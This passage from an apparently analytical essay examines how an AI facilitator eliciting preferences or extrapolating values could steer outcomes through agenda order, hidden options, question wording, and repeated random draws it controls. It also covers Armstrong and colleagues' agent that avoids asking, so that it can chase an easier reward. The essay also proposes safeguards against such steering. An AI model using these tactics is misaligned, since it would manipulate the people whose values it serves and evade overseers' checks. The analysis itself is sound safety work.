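Banchio and colleagues call their paper a theoretical exercise, and several of its results depend on how the user judges a group. If Dee judged each group by its best member, she would pick the group containing the reserve and end with the reserve, whatever questions the assistant asked. If she were cautious and judged each group by its worst member, the assistant could steer her to anything except the mine. The model also assumes that she learns each average exactly and without effort, and that she does not think ahead to the next question.

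So far, the user also cannot leave, and the assistant cannot hide any options from her. Banchio and colleagues relax both assumptions. If she may leave, and the assistant does not know how readily she would, its best strategy is to sometimes show longer lists, in case she would leave if a particular option were missing. If she can't leave and knows nothing about hidden options, the assistant can show her only its own favorite. The lower limit on what she gets then disappears, so Dee could end up with the mine. A person inside a simulation would be in much the same position, since she could neither leave nor look up the options the facilitator had left out.

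Many systems that choose their questions adaptively aim only to learn what a person wants. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that asks people to compare two options at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of their preferences and searches possible sequences of later questions for the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. A facilitator could use the same kind of search to find the questions most likely to lead to the outcome it wanted. The method assumes that a person already has stable preferences, which her answers reveal with some error. If answering changes what she thinks, even a well-meaning questioner will influence the result.

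### Order effects in moral judgment

There is good evidence that answering one moral question can change the answer to the next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and others pairs of similar moral cases in different orders. In one of these cases, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path. Most people think Switch is acceptable and Push is not.

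When Push came first, 73 percent of philosophers gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 54 percent when Switch came first. The figures for people outside universities were 68 and 53 percent, so philosophical training did not reduce the effect of order. People who have just condemned pushing tend to rate flipping the switch more harshly too, but people who have just approved of flipping the switch still condemn pushing.

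The order also seemed to affect the principles that philosophers accepted afterward (Schwitzgebel, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 2012). The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction, the gap widened, with 70 percent endorsing it in one group and 28 percent in the other.

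Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger study, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. The order of the cases again affected how people judged them. Respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating 45 percent of the time when Push came first and 24 percent when Switch did. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. Telling people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effect, although it doubled the median time they spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds.

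The effect on principles did not appear again. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing Push or a similar case first. The effect on cases may partly reflect ordinary learning, since someone who judges Switch after Push has seen one more case than someone who judges it first, and may have good reason to judge it differently. Everyone had seen both cases before answering the question about principles, so that question is a better test of whether order matters once people have the same information. The evidence from that question is mixed.

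The wording of a question had a larger effect than its order. In another part of the study, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky response when the description counted deaths, and 32 percent when it counted lives saved, although the two descriptions were equivalent.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, consider order effects too small to explain large changes in moral belief, and they warn against generalizing from runaway boxcars to other moral questions. In the 2012 study, seeing Push first moved the average rating of Switch by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But in the larger study the shift was a full point, from 3.2 to 4.2, which took the average across the neutral midpoint of 4, from slightly good to slightly bad. A facilitator that needed only a majority could use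 a shift that size.

The order of cases has reversed a majority decision in at least one experiment. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants in total. In the first, participants acted as judges and decided whether a hospital patient who wished to die could do so on the premises, so that his organs could save two others. 62 percent granted the application of a patient with multiple sclerosis when his case came first, but only 39 percent did when they had already decided the case of a patient with depression, which most refused.

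The direction of an order effect is harder to predict. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), earlier research found that only judgments of normally acceptable acts shift, and only right after a case that people find unacceptable. That would fit *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, which put an unrelated item between two boxcar cases and found no order effect. But Troop and Lagnado's second study did not fit this pattern. Participants judged shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. A crew that had secretly chosen a sleeping apprentice seemed less reasonable to participants who had just considered a crew that drew lots. The more acceptable case came first, and it pushed the two judgments further apart.

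Sixty-one percent of those participants thought the first case had not influenced them, so asking people whether the order affected their answers would be a poor way to check a facilitator.

### Simulated respondents

Language models are the obvious way to simulate voters at present, and their answers also depend on the order of the questions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes a housing survey that asked about nearby and distant developments in both orders. The order changed the estimated effect of distance by between 0.10 and 0.37 for all four models tested. For human respondents the change was about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not compare models and people directly, so the result does not establish that the models were more sensitive.

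Models differ a good deal in how much order affects their answers. *CAPE* (2025) found that the order of items in a personality test hardly affected GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo but changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options moved the average answers of simulated demographic groups by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such effects are generally modest in human surveys. The models in *CAPE* are old and the one in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* is very small, so a facilitator built on a much stronger model might be less affected by order.

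It is still unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study in which models judged which of two wrongs was worse. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because models are known to favor options in certain positions. This cancels a simple preference for the first or second option within a question, but not the influence of earlier questions on later ones.

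A simulated voter could make an extrapolation wrong by being too stable or too easily swayed. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same survey experiment as people and found that the models reproduced the direction of several human effects but not consistently their size. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) points out that human studies sample many respondents, whereas studies of models typically treat the model's probabilities for its next word as the answers of one synthetic respondent. If question order shifts those probabilities, it is unclear whether the model is imitating how people change their minds or merely reacting to the layout of the text.

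### Being asked makes people check less

An AI's questions can also affect how carefully people examine its later proposals. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was on the screen throughout.

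| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, although they did not trust it more in general. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations they saw were based on their answers, while those shown to other people were based on guesses about their preferences.

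A better fit does not as easily explain where people missed the errors. Among those who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a recommendation when its error concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the error lay elsewhere, even though both kinds of recommendation followed the same number of stated preferences. People explicitly pointed out 23 percent of the errors in matters they had been asked about and 37 percent of the others. For instance, someone who had said she would install a smart lock herself might see a plan for self-installation and overlook that the lock would arrive a week too late.

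The stakes were low, and Zheng and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so the assistant was not choosing its questions to hide anything. A facilitator could deliberately choose its questions to hide errors. If living people had to approve a finished extrapolation, the facilitator could first ask them about the matters on which the result departed furthest from what they wanted, and follow their stated preferences there in every visible detail.

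## Experiments with human agenda setters and AI facilitators

The legal scholar Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott are among the few people who have designed an agenda to get the outcome they wanted and then published an account of it. Ten years earlier, Plott had worked out the conditions under which an unbeaten option exists. Later experimenters mostly studied committees that nobody controlled, or agenda setters who could make only one proposal. Researchers have recently begun to put language models in charge of group discussions.

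### An agenda for a flying club

Levine and Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its aircraft. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), the club planned to decide the size and composition of the fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still had strong, conflicting opinions. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

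Their agenda was a series of questions, each of which ruled out some of the remaining fleets. The club ended up with the fleet the agenda setters wanted, and they published an account in 1977. Comparing every pair among 300 fleets would take 44,850 votes, but nine questions would be enough if each halved the list, so members had good reason to accept this kind of agenda.

An agenda like this can work without a majority cycle. Members choose between groups of fleets, so the result depends on how they judge a group. Levine and Plott considered that people might judge a group by its best option, its worst, or the average. Suppose a member must choose between a group of two fleets that she values at 10 and 1 and a group of two that she values at 7 and 6. If she judges by the best fleet, she votes for the first group. If she judges by the worst or the average, she votes for the second. A setter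 who knows how members judge groups can arrange the groups to favor the outcome they want. The assistant that steered Dee to the research station used much the same method on one person.

The club could not repeat its meeting with a different agenda, so Levine and Plott turned to laboratory groups. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. But they did not yet know the limits of that range or exactly why the method worked, and they called their results a first step. The method would probably fail if members could see where the questions were leading, for example from a straw poll on whole fleets before the first vote.

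### Committees that nobody controlled

In the same year, Plott and the political scientist Morris Fiorina published *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), the first of more than a dozen similar studies. They asked committees of five to choose a point in a two-dimensional space, and paid each member more the closer the choice was to that member's ideal point. The default was an unattractive point at the edge of the space. Once a neutral experimenter had called on them, any member could propose an alternative or propose to stop, and the committee decided by majority vote.

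In one series of Fiorina and Plott's experiments, a member's ideal point was unbeaten, and committees chose points close to it. In another, they moved that point slightly, so that every option lost to some other. By McKelvey's theorem, a chain of votes could then lead anywhere, but the committees' choices were only slightly more scattered and still lay near the middle. Committees behaved quite differently when little money was at stake, which made Fiorina and Plott doubt experiments that gave participants no reason to care.

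In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (1980), Kormendi and Plott found that unbeaten options, which experimenters call the *core*, also predicted choices fairly well under both simple majority rule and a more restrictive procedure. But *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reported that the existence of an unbeaten option did not by itself determine what committees chose when members could talk freely. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points, but had each committee decide repeatedly. Over time the outcomes drifted away from the unbeaten option, and again, removing that option made no noticeable difference.

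The uncovered set has been a better predictor. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) ran experiments with groups of five on computers and groups of 35 on paper. The outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with the set when the experimenters changed people's preferences. Two years earlier, the same four researchers had reexamined most of the existing experiments and found more than 90 percent of the outcomes inside the set.

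The uncovered set gives a fairly weak prediction when a group has no clear center, because the set can then be large. But it excludes any option that everyone likes less than some other option. Whatever beats the better option also beats the worse one, so the better option covers the worse one. These committees would therefore almost never have reached the end of the five-vote path through the triangle, which all three voters liked less than the default.

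If a proposal was too far from the center, any other committee member could suggest one closer to it. The results are good evidence that majority voting is orderly when everyone can make proposals, but weak evidence about what happens when a facilitator makes them all.

### Human setters who hold back

Some experiments gave one person the sole right to make proposals. In the 1980s, the political scientists Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller found that such agenda setters did not use all the power they had in theory. An experiment in Cologne in 2012 and 2013, with 240 participants in committees of five, had a similar result.

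Each committee made 20 consecutive decisions in the same space, 200 units wide and 150 high. Before each decision, a computer randomly picked one member, who could keep the default or propose a single alternative for a majority vote. The outcome became the next default. Members could see how much every option would pay everyone, up to 1,000 tokens for an outcome at a member's own ideal point, so setters knew the voters' material interests exactly. The experimenters varied how far apart the ideal points were and whether there was an option that no other could defeat in a majority vote.

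| Ideal points | Unbeaten option? | Average distance from one outcome to the next | Setter's average gain over the previous period, when someone else was setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | yes | 6.0 units | 51 tokens |
| Close together | no | 9.4 units | 77 tokens |
| Far apart | yes | 24.9 units | 119 tokens |
| Far apart | no | 27.5 units | 160 tokens |

The distance between people's ideal points mattered much more than whether an unbeaten option existed. Committees that had an unbeaten option chose it in only 90 of 480 decisions, and most of the committees that chose it went on to choose something else. Self-interested voters would have settled on it, because they would accept only proposals that brought the group closer to it.

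Members clearly gained from being the setter, but those picked twice in a row gained only about 10 tokens from their second turn. In the model by Ali and colleagues, a setter's power comes largely from repeated turns. The experiment did not test a planned chain of votes, because nobody could count on a second turn. Members were also paid for every outcome, so a setter would have lost money by passing through a bad option to reach a better one.

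Many setters seem to have held back because they cared about fairness. In a quarter of decisions, they proposed something that paid them less than the default. Voters cared too, and were more likely to accept a proposal if it raised the lowest payment in the group. An AI facilitator might not share the setters' restraint, but it could still face voters who care about fairness. At each step of the five-vote path, two voters gain far less than the third loses, so if the winners gave even a little weight to the loser's interests, they would reject every step.

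Control over the order of votes alone may be worth less. In *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, Casella studied committees that vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, with one bonus vote that each member may add to any of them. A chair who sets the order can use it to signal which proposals matter most to him. In the laboratory, control of the order made no difference to anyone's payoffs. The proposals did not compete with one another as the three plans for the lifeless planets do, so the result does not contradict the theory of cycles.

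Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) point out that voters who dislike agenda manipulation may turn against the setter. They designed an experiment in which a chair's control over the order of bills matters only if committee members return favors. Each bill benefits a single member, so it can pass only if others vote for it in the hope of getting something back. The reciprocity that makes such deals possible could also lead members to punish a chair who exploited the order, but only if they noticed what the chair was doing.

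### Language models as facilitators

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model that leads a discussion changes what people decide. A total of 879 people completed the two studies, in which groups of three divided $7,200 of real donations among nine charities.

Each group went through three rounds. In each round, the members saw three of the charities, privately wrote down how they would split the money, discussed the question by text for five minutes, and then privately wrote down a split again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the actual donations. In the first study, 204 people tried three different models as facilitators. In the second, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of those two rounds, the model summarized the discussion.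 In the other, it watched for a list of problems, such as drifting off topic or agreeing too early, and responded with questions or prompts.

Neither strategy significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, because even without a facilitator, the typical group reached the maximum score after talking. The split that groups agreed on did change for at least one charity. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower when the facilitator watched for problems than when there was no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower when the facilitator gave summaries. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33.3 percent that each charity would get in an equal split.

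Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", but they treat it as an exploratory finding because they designed the study to measure agreement. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. These two shifts are harder to dismiss because both had p-values below 0.001, which would stay below 0.02 after multiplying by 18 to correct for the number of comparisons. They would be less convincing if the test treated the three members of a group as independent. Most groups ended in nearly complete agreement, so their three answers count as little more than one, and correcting for that could turn a p-value of 0.001 into one of about 0.06. A second experiment that named the charity in advance would be a better test.

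The facilitators' repetition of participants' proposals appears to explain only part of the shifts. In the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated splits that participants had suggested, including unusual ones. Repetition can make an unusual number more prominent and seem more respectable, so that people start from it when they choose their own. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied most, as one would expect if unusual proposals were responsible. But repeating unusual proposals could raise a charity's share as easily as lower it, unless most of the unusual proposals for this charity were low. Repetition also doesn't explain why the strategy built around summaries produced the smaller of the two shifts.

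The facilitators had the opportunity to influence people. When Gemini summarized, it wrote an average of 186 words per round, while the three people together wrote 128. In the first study, where the prompt set a goal of consensus but no strategy, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words and the group wrote 100. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared a language model with human facilitators and also found that the model wrote much longer messages. Participants liked how it organized information but found it more distracting than a human facilitator.

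In the charity experiment, a weighted average of the splits that people wrote down determined the donations. The groups never voted between pairs of options, so no majority cycle was involved. If the facilitator changed the result, it did so by changing which split people preferred. That is closer to persuasion, or to the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in moral judgments, than to agenda setting in McKelvey's model, which takes preferences as fixed.

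Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many of those who preferred one of the two strategies said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but turns were divided about as unevenly as before, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages of their own. Those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. Participants' reported satisfaction would therefore have been a poor indicator of whether the facilitator had changed where their money went.

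Facilitation had a much clearer benefit in an experiment where the question had a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Without a facilitator, 32.6 percent of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5 percent when GPT-5 facilitated, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

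GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best. When new messages arrived, it rated three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative. If the highest rating was above 70, it wrote that kind of message. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator.

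Facilitated groups also sent about 60 percent more messages of agreement, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. In this task, some of that agreement was good, because more groups agreed on the right candidate. Nobody has an answer key for a value question, so it would be much harder to tell whether people agreed because they had learned something or because the facilitator had given them all the same starting point.

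### What nobody has tested yet

Experiments support the claims that the right to make a single proposal is valuable and that outcomes tend toward the center when anyone can make proposals. The central part of McKelvey's argument still seems to lack a direct test. In such a test, one setter would know everyone's preferences and lead sincere voters through a long series of votes to an outcome chosen in advance. The flying club experiment came closest, but its agenda narrowed down a list instead of following a chain of options that each beat the last.

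Real-time agenda control also seems to be untested in the laboratory. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper by Ali and colleagues, is purely theoretical. However, its example with four options and three voters would be easy to run with people. The most interesting case might be a group in which only some people look ahead.

In that example, the facilitator first proposes replacing z with y. The proposal passes if all three voters are sincere or if all three look ahead. But suppose voter 1 is sincere and voter 2 looks ahead, expecting the others to look ahead too. Voter 1 votes against y because it is their last choice. Voter 2 votes against it because they expect rejecting it to lead to x, their favorite, and accepting it to lead to w, their last choice. The proposal fails by two votes to one, whatever voter 3 does. A facilitator that did not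 know who was looking ahead could therefore lose a vote that both simple versions of the theory predict it would win.

No experiment seems to have tested an AI that deliberately designs an agenda. In the charity study, nobody told Gemini to favor or disfavor any charity, and in the hiring study, GPT-5 chose when and how to intervene but had no candidate to promote. The charity study also used the smaller models in their families, and current models are far more capable.

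The charity task could be adapted for this purpose. Because the three shares must add up to 100 percent, the possible splits form a two-dimensional space. If each member prefers whichever split is closer to their ideal, every split loses to some other split unless the three members' ideal splits lie on one line. An AI that knew those ideals could try to steer the group toward a randomly assigned target by choosing which two splits it voted on next. The experimenters could then compare its results with those of an AI that proposed splits at random. The AI would have less room for large swings than the facilitator had in the triangle, because no charity can receive a negative share. The voters might also care about fairness, as those in Cologne did, and refuse to make one member much worse off for a tiny gain of their own.

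## Procedures that limit whoever sets the questions

An agenda setter may be free to choose the options, order the votes, decide when to stop, and adapt each question to the last answer. Most safeguards remove only one of these freedoms, so designers of an extrapolation would probably need several, though some safeguards conflict with each other.

### Counting every comparison at once

The order of votes matters because each vote eliminates an option. If voters instead rank a whole list and a rule combines their rankings into a result, the facilitator has no voting order to control.

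One such rule, the Borda rule, is already widely used, though rarely under that name. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual way of fitting a reward model to people's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, if there are enough comparisons and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, so it depends on which alternatives the developers include.

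Under this rule, Ada, Bo and Cem's three plans for the lifeless planets tie at three points each. Suppose the facilitator adds a fourth plan, studying the planets with slightly worse instruments, and everyone ranks it just below studying them properly.

| Plan | Ada | Bo | Cem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Study | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Study with worse instruments | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
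| Preserve | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Studying now wins. A slightly worse version of settling or preserving would have made that plan win instead.

Language models are especially prone to this problem because they can produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. The remedy depends on a measure of closeness, which somebody has to choose.

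Whoever sets the questions can influence the result as effectively by removing options as by adding them. Feld and Grofman (1988) show in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* that if the list of options includes every point in a two-dimensional value space, the Borda winner is the average of the ideal points. For A, B and C that is (1.33, 1.33), and no agenda can change it. But if the list covers only part of the space, the winner can change.

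Suppose, to adapt an example from Feld and Grofman, that seven people use the Borda count to decide how much extra risk to accept. Four want 0, two want 10 and one wants 16. If the list of options extends far enough in both directions, 0 wins. If the facilitator lists only the levels from 0 to 16, 10 wins, although a majority wants exactly 0 and nobody wants any of the missing levels. With the full list, the four people who want 0 would have ranked everything between −10 and 0 above 10, which would have greatly lowered 10's score. Feld and Grofman recommend the Borda count only where "the set of alternatives is unambiguously defined".

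The Schulze method is harder to manipulate with near-copies. It compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest win. One option ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. Settling, studying and preserving still tie when the plan for worse instruments is on the list.

Adding an option that is not a copy can still change the result. If A, B and C choose between (1, 1) and their three ideal points, (1, 1) wins outright. If the facilitator adds (2.9, 2.9), all five options tie, and the result depends on the designers' tie-breaking rule.

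Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground, uses the Schulze voting method to choose among draft statements. But it also writes the drafts and predicts how each participant would rank them, so the voting method limits only part of the system's influence.

A third rule, the *maximal lottery*, assigns each option a probability so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes it for aligning language models, and Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a model's behavior as a whole. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under a standard model of how people make comparisons, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a substantially smaller worst-case loss of total satisfaction than the maximal lottery.

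Exact copies of an option do not affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used maximal lotteries to select language models and found that the lotteries can favor models that severely underperform for some groups of users. Their alternative maximizes performance under the worst plausible shift in the preference data, but somebody has to decide which shifts are plausible.

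All these rules are also easier to state than to build into an AI. Halpern and colleagues describe reward models that must score every response with the same limited set of parameters. Such a model can score one response below another even if everyone prefers the first.

### Requiring more than a majority

A facilitator finds it harder to build a chain of winning proposals if each one needs more votes. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how many are enough. Suppose the possible outcomes form a bounded convex region with *m* dimensions, and voters have continuous, convex preferences. An unbeaten option is certain to exist if and only if a proposal needs more than

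*m*/(*m* + 1)

of the votes. The threshold is two-thirds in two dimensions, 91 percent in ten and 97 percent in thirty. For a finite list of *T* options it is (*T* − 1)/*T*, or 99.9 percent for 1,024 possible futures.

The triangle is the worst case in two dimensions. Crès and Ünver (2005) explain why in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. From any point inside the triangle, moving to the nearest point on the side joining two of the voters brings both of them closer to what they want, so two-thirds of the voters can always agree on a change. If a proposal needs more than two-thirds, A, B and C must all agree, and no proposal can beat a point in the triangle. The facilitator's first proposal would then fail, and the default of (1, 1) would stand.

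Large populations may need a much smaller supermajority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no proposal can win 64 percent of the vote against the mean voter's favorite option, in any number of dimensions. The main condition is roughly that voters' ideal points thin out smoothly from a single concentration. Under that condition, any line through the average leaves at least 36 percent of voters on each side. With Euclidean preferences, a rival to the average option can attract only voters on its own side of such a line.

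A population split into three equal camps does not meet this condition. Each of the five proposals on the path through the triangle won two-thirds of the votes, so a 64 percent rule would not have stopped any of them. Designers who relied on the lower threshold would need to know that extrapolated humanity was not split this way.

Requiring a proposal to offer larger gains could partly substitute for requiring more votes. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, argue that actual majorities may be stable partly because people do not act on every small difference. In one version of their model, voters support a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point than the current option by some fixed percentage. Their theorem guarantees an option that no majority would replace if that percentage is above about 13.4 in two dimensions, or above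 about 29.3 in any number of dimensions.

They offer this to explain how people vote, but an extrapolation could use it as a rule. In the triangle, the 13.4 percent version would make (1, 1) unbeatable. On the five-vote path, no voter came even 5 percent closer to their ideal point in any single vote. The rule would also block some good proposals, such as one that brought everyone 10 percent closer.

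Stricter rules make the default harder to change, which gives more power to whoever chose it. If the default were B's ideal point and changes required unanimity, B could keep it forever, although A and C would both prefer (0, 0). The agenda setter also keeps some power if the default is bad. From (5, 5), the facilitator could win unanimous approval for either A's ideal point or (2, 2). It could not get B's ideal point, because C prefers (5, 5), and a series of unanimous votes cannot lead to a point that any voter likes less than the starting point.

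### Comparing the end with the start

A safeguard that takes much less work is to hold one more vote, between the final result and the original default. The table applies this check to every option where the facilitator might have stopped on its way through the triangle.

| Final result | Votes for it against (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (2.9, 2.9) | 2 of 3 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 1 of 3 |
| (6.7, 1.0) | 1 of 3 |
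| (−6.6, 1.0) | 0 of 3 |
| (2.9, 10.5) | 0 of 3 |
| (−5, −1), the facilitator's goal | 0 of 3 |

Only the first proposal passes. The check makes the rest of the path useless to the facilitator, even one that still controls every question and knows exactly how people will answer.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a similar check for referendums. Only an option that beats the status quo directly can replace it, and the rules can also require a supermajority. The purposes of such requirements include protecting the status quo from accidental majorities and preventing it from cycling.

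The facilitator can still choose any option that beats the default. In the triangle, these options form three narrow regions that extend from (1, 1) almost to (3, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The closest the facilitator can get to its goal is a point just short of (−1, 1), about 4.5 units from the goal.

The check has to compare each result with the original default. If the AI runs a new extrapolation every year and compares each result only with the previous year's, the five proposals could come from five separate extrapolations, all of which would pass. The default also has to be out of the facilitator's control.

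Voters have more protection if they can make proposals themselves, such as a return to (1, 1). But the group then needs some other way to decide when to stop, because without a Condorcet winner someone can always propose an option that beats the current one. Simulated voters would also need a way to submit proposals that the facilitator could not block.

The right to reopen earlier answers has a similar drawback, and a setter can use it to win support. Ali and colleagues mention the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which Congress set to expire in 2010. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry provisions "critical to my decision to support this legislation" because they would let Congress revisit it. Congress extended the cuts to 2012 before they expired. Voters who accept a proposal because they can reconsider it later are relying on what the later agenda will contain.

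### Publishing the agenda in advance

A facilitator that has to publish a fixed agenda can't adapt it to the answers, and if voters look ahead, it can't get them to choose any option that the default covers. Sincere voters gain nothing directly from publication, because the facilitator could publish all six proposals that lead to (−5, −1) and A, B and C would still pass each one.

Publishing the agenda lets other people work out where it leads, so they can spot large swings or demand a final comparison with the default. Publication helps most if the facilitator must do it before questioning or simulating anyone, because it then has to guess what the voters want.

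The published agenda also has to be a plain list rather than a branching plan, which specifies the facilitator's next proposal for every possible series of answers. Ali and colleagues find that a setter who can commit to a branching plan gets its favorite among all the options that a chain of majority votes can reach, even if voters look ahead. In a value space without an unbeaten option, that is usually its favorite overall. Unlike a plain list, a branching plan lets the setter threaten voters with a bad option that appears only if they reject the current proposal.

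The drawback of a plain list is that it allows no follow-up questions. If an AI extrapolating Cem's values could not ask him why he prefers settling the planets to studying them, it might misunderstand what he wants.

### Random order and repeated runs

Drawing the order at random prevents the facilitator from choosing it. With Ada, Bo and Cem, each plan then wins a third of the time.

The facilitator can still change the odds by changing the list of plans. Suppose it adds the plan to study the planets with worse instruments, and the four plans are put to pairwise votes in random order. Settling then wins in 5 of every 12 orders, one of the two study plans in 4, and preserving in 3. The extra study plan helps settling because settling beats both study plans and preserving loses to both.

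Designers could run the extrapolation many times instead of once, drawing a new random order each time, and act only if the results agree. With the original three plans, the chance that ten runs all agree is about 1 in 20,000, so the test would almost certainly reveal the cycle. Weaker effects take more runs to detect; if 5 percent of orders give a different result, for example, 59 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing one. When the runs disagree, the default could stand, or people could decide for themselves. Requiring agreement fits Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act only where extrapolated wishes cohere, but an AI that followed this rule might seldom act.

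Comparing runs does little to reveal influences that they all share, such as the wording of the questions, a bias in the simulated voters, or the list of options. If the facilitator leaves out preserving, for example, settling beats studying in every run. Separate teams could each draw up their own list, which would make agreement a harder test to pass.

Choosing the order of questions at random doesn't limit the facilitator if it controls the randomness, because it could keep drawing orders until it liked the result. With three equally likely results, ten draws would produce the one it wanted at least once 98 percent of the time, and it could truthfully report that the final order came from a random draw. It could also rerun the extrapolation and discard the runs that didn't give the result it wanted. A questioner may also randomize for its own benefit, as an assistant does when it opens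 with a random question because it doesn't know what the user wants.

Someone other than the facilitator must therefore make the draw, after the facilitator submits its final list, and keep a record of every run.

### Learning that the AI cannot steer

All these procedures restrict what the facilitator may do. Another approach is to define what the facilitator is trying to learn so that it gains nothing by choosing its questions strategically. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its goal while acting on it. Such an AI may prefer to learn a goal that is easy to achieve.

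In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's choices do not change the goal it expects to learn. More exactly, let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, π a policy for choosing actions, and *e*(*h*) the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward,

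Σ *P*(*h* | π) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every π. The child's process is unriggable if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, since asking either one leads to each career half the time.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the AI's observations serve only as evidence about a goal that the world has already settled. If μ stands for a way the world might be, the probability of a reward function *R* after history *h* must have the form

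*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) *P*(μ | *h*).

The AI's actions can affect what it finds out about μ, but not which *R* goes with which μ. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with simple agents on a small grid. In one case, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, which gave it a reason not to ask either of them. Without asking, it stayed officially undecided between the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money. Judged by the doctor's goal, it did worse than if it had gone straight for the stethoscope.

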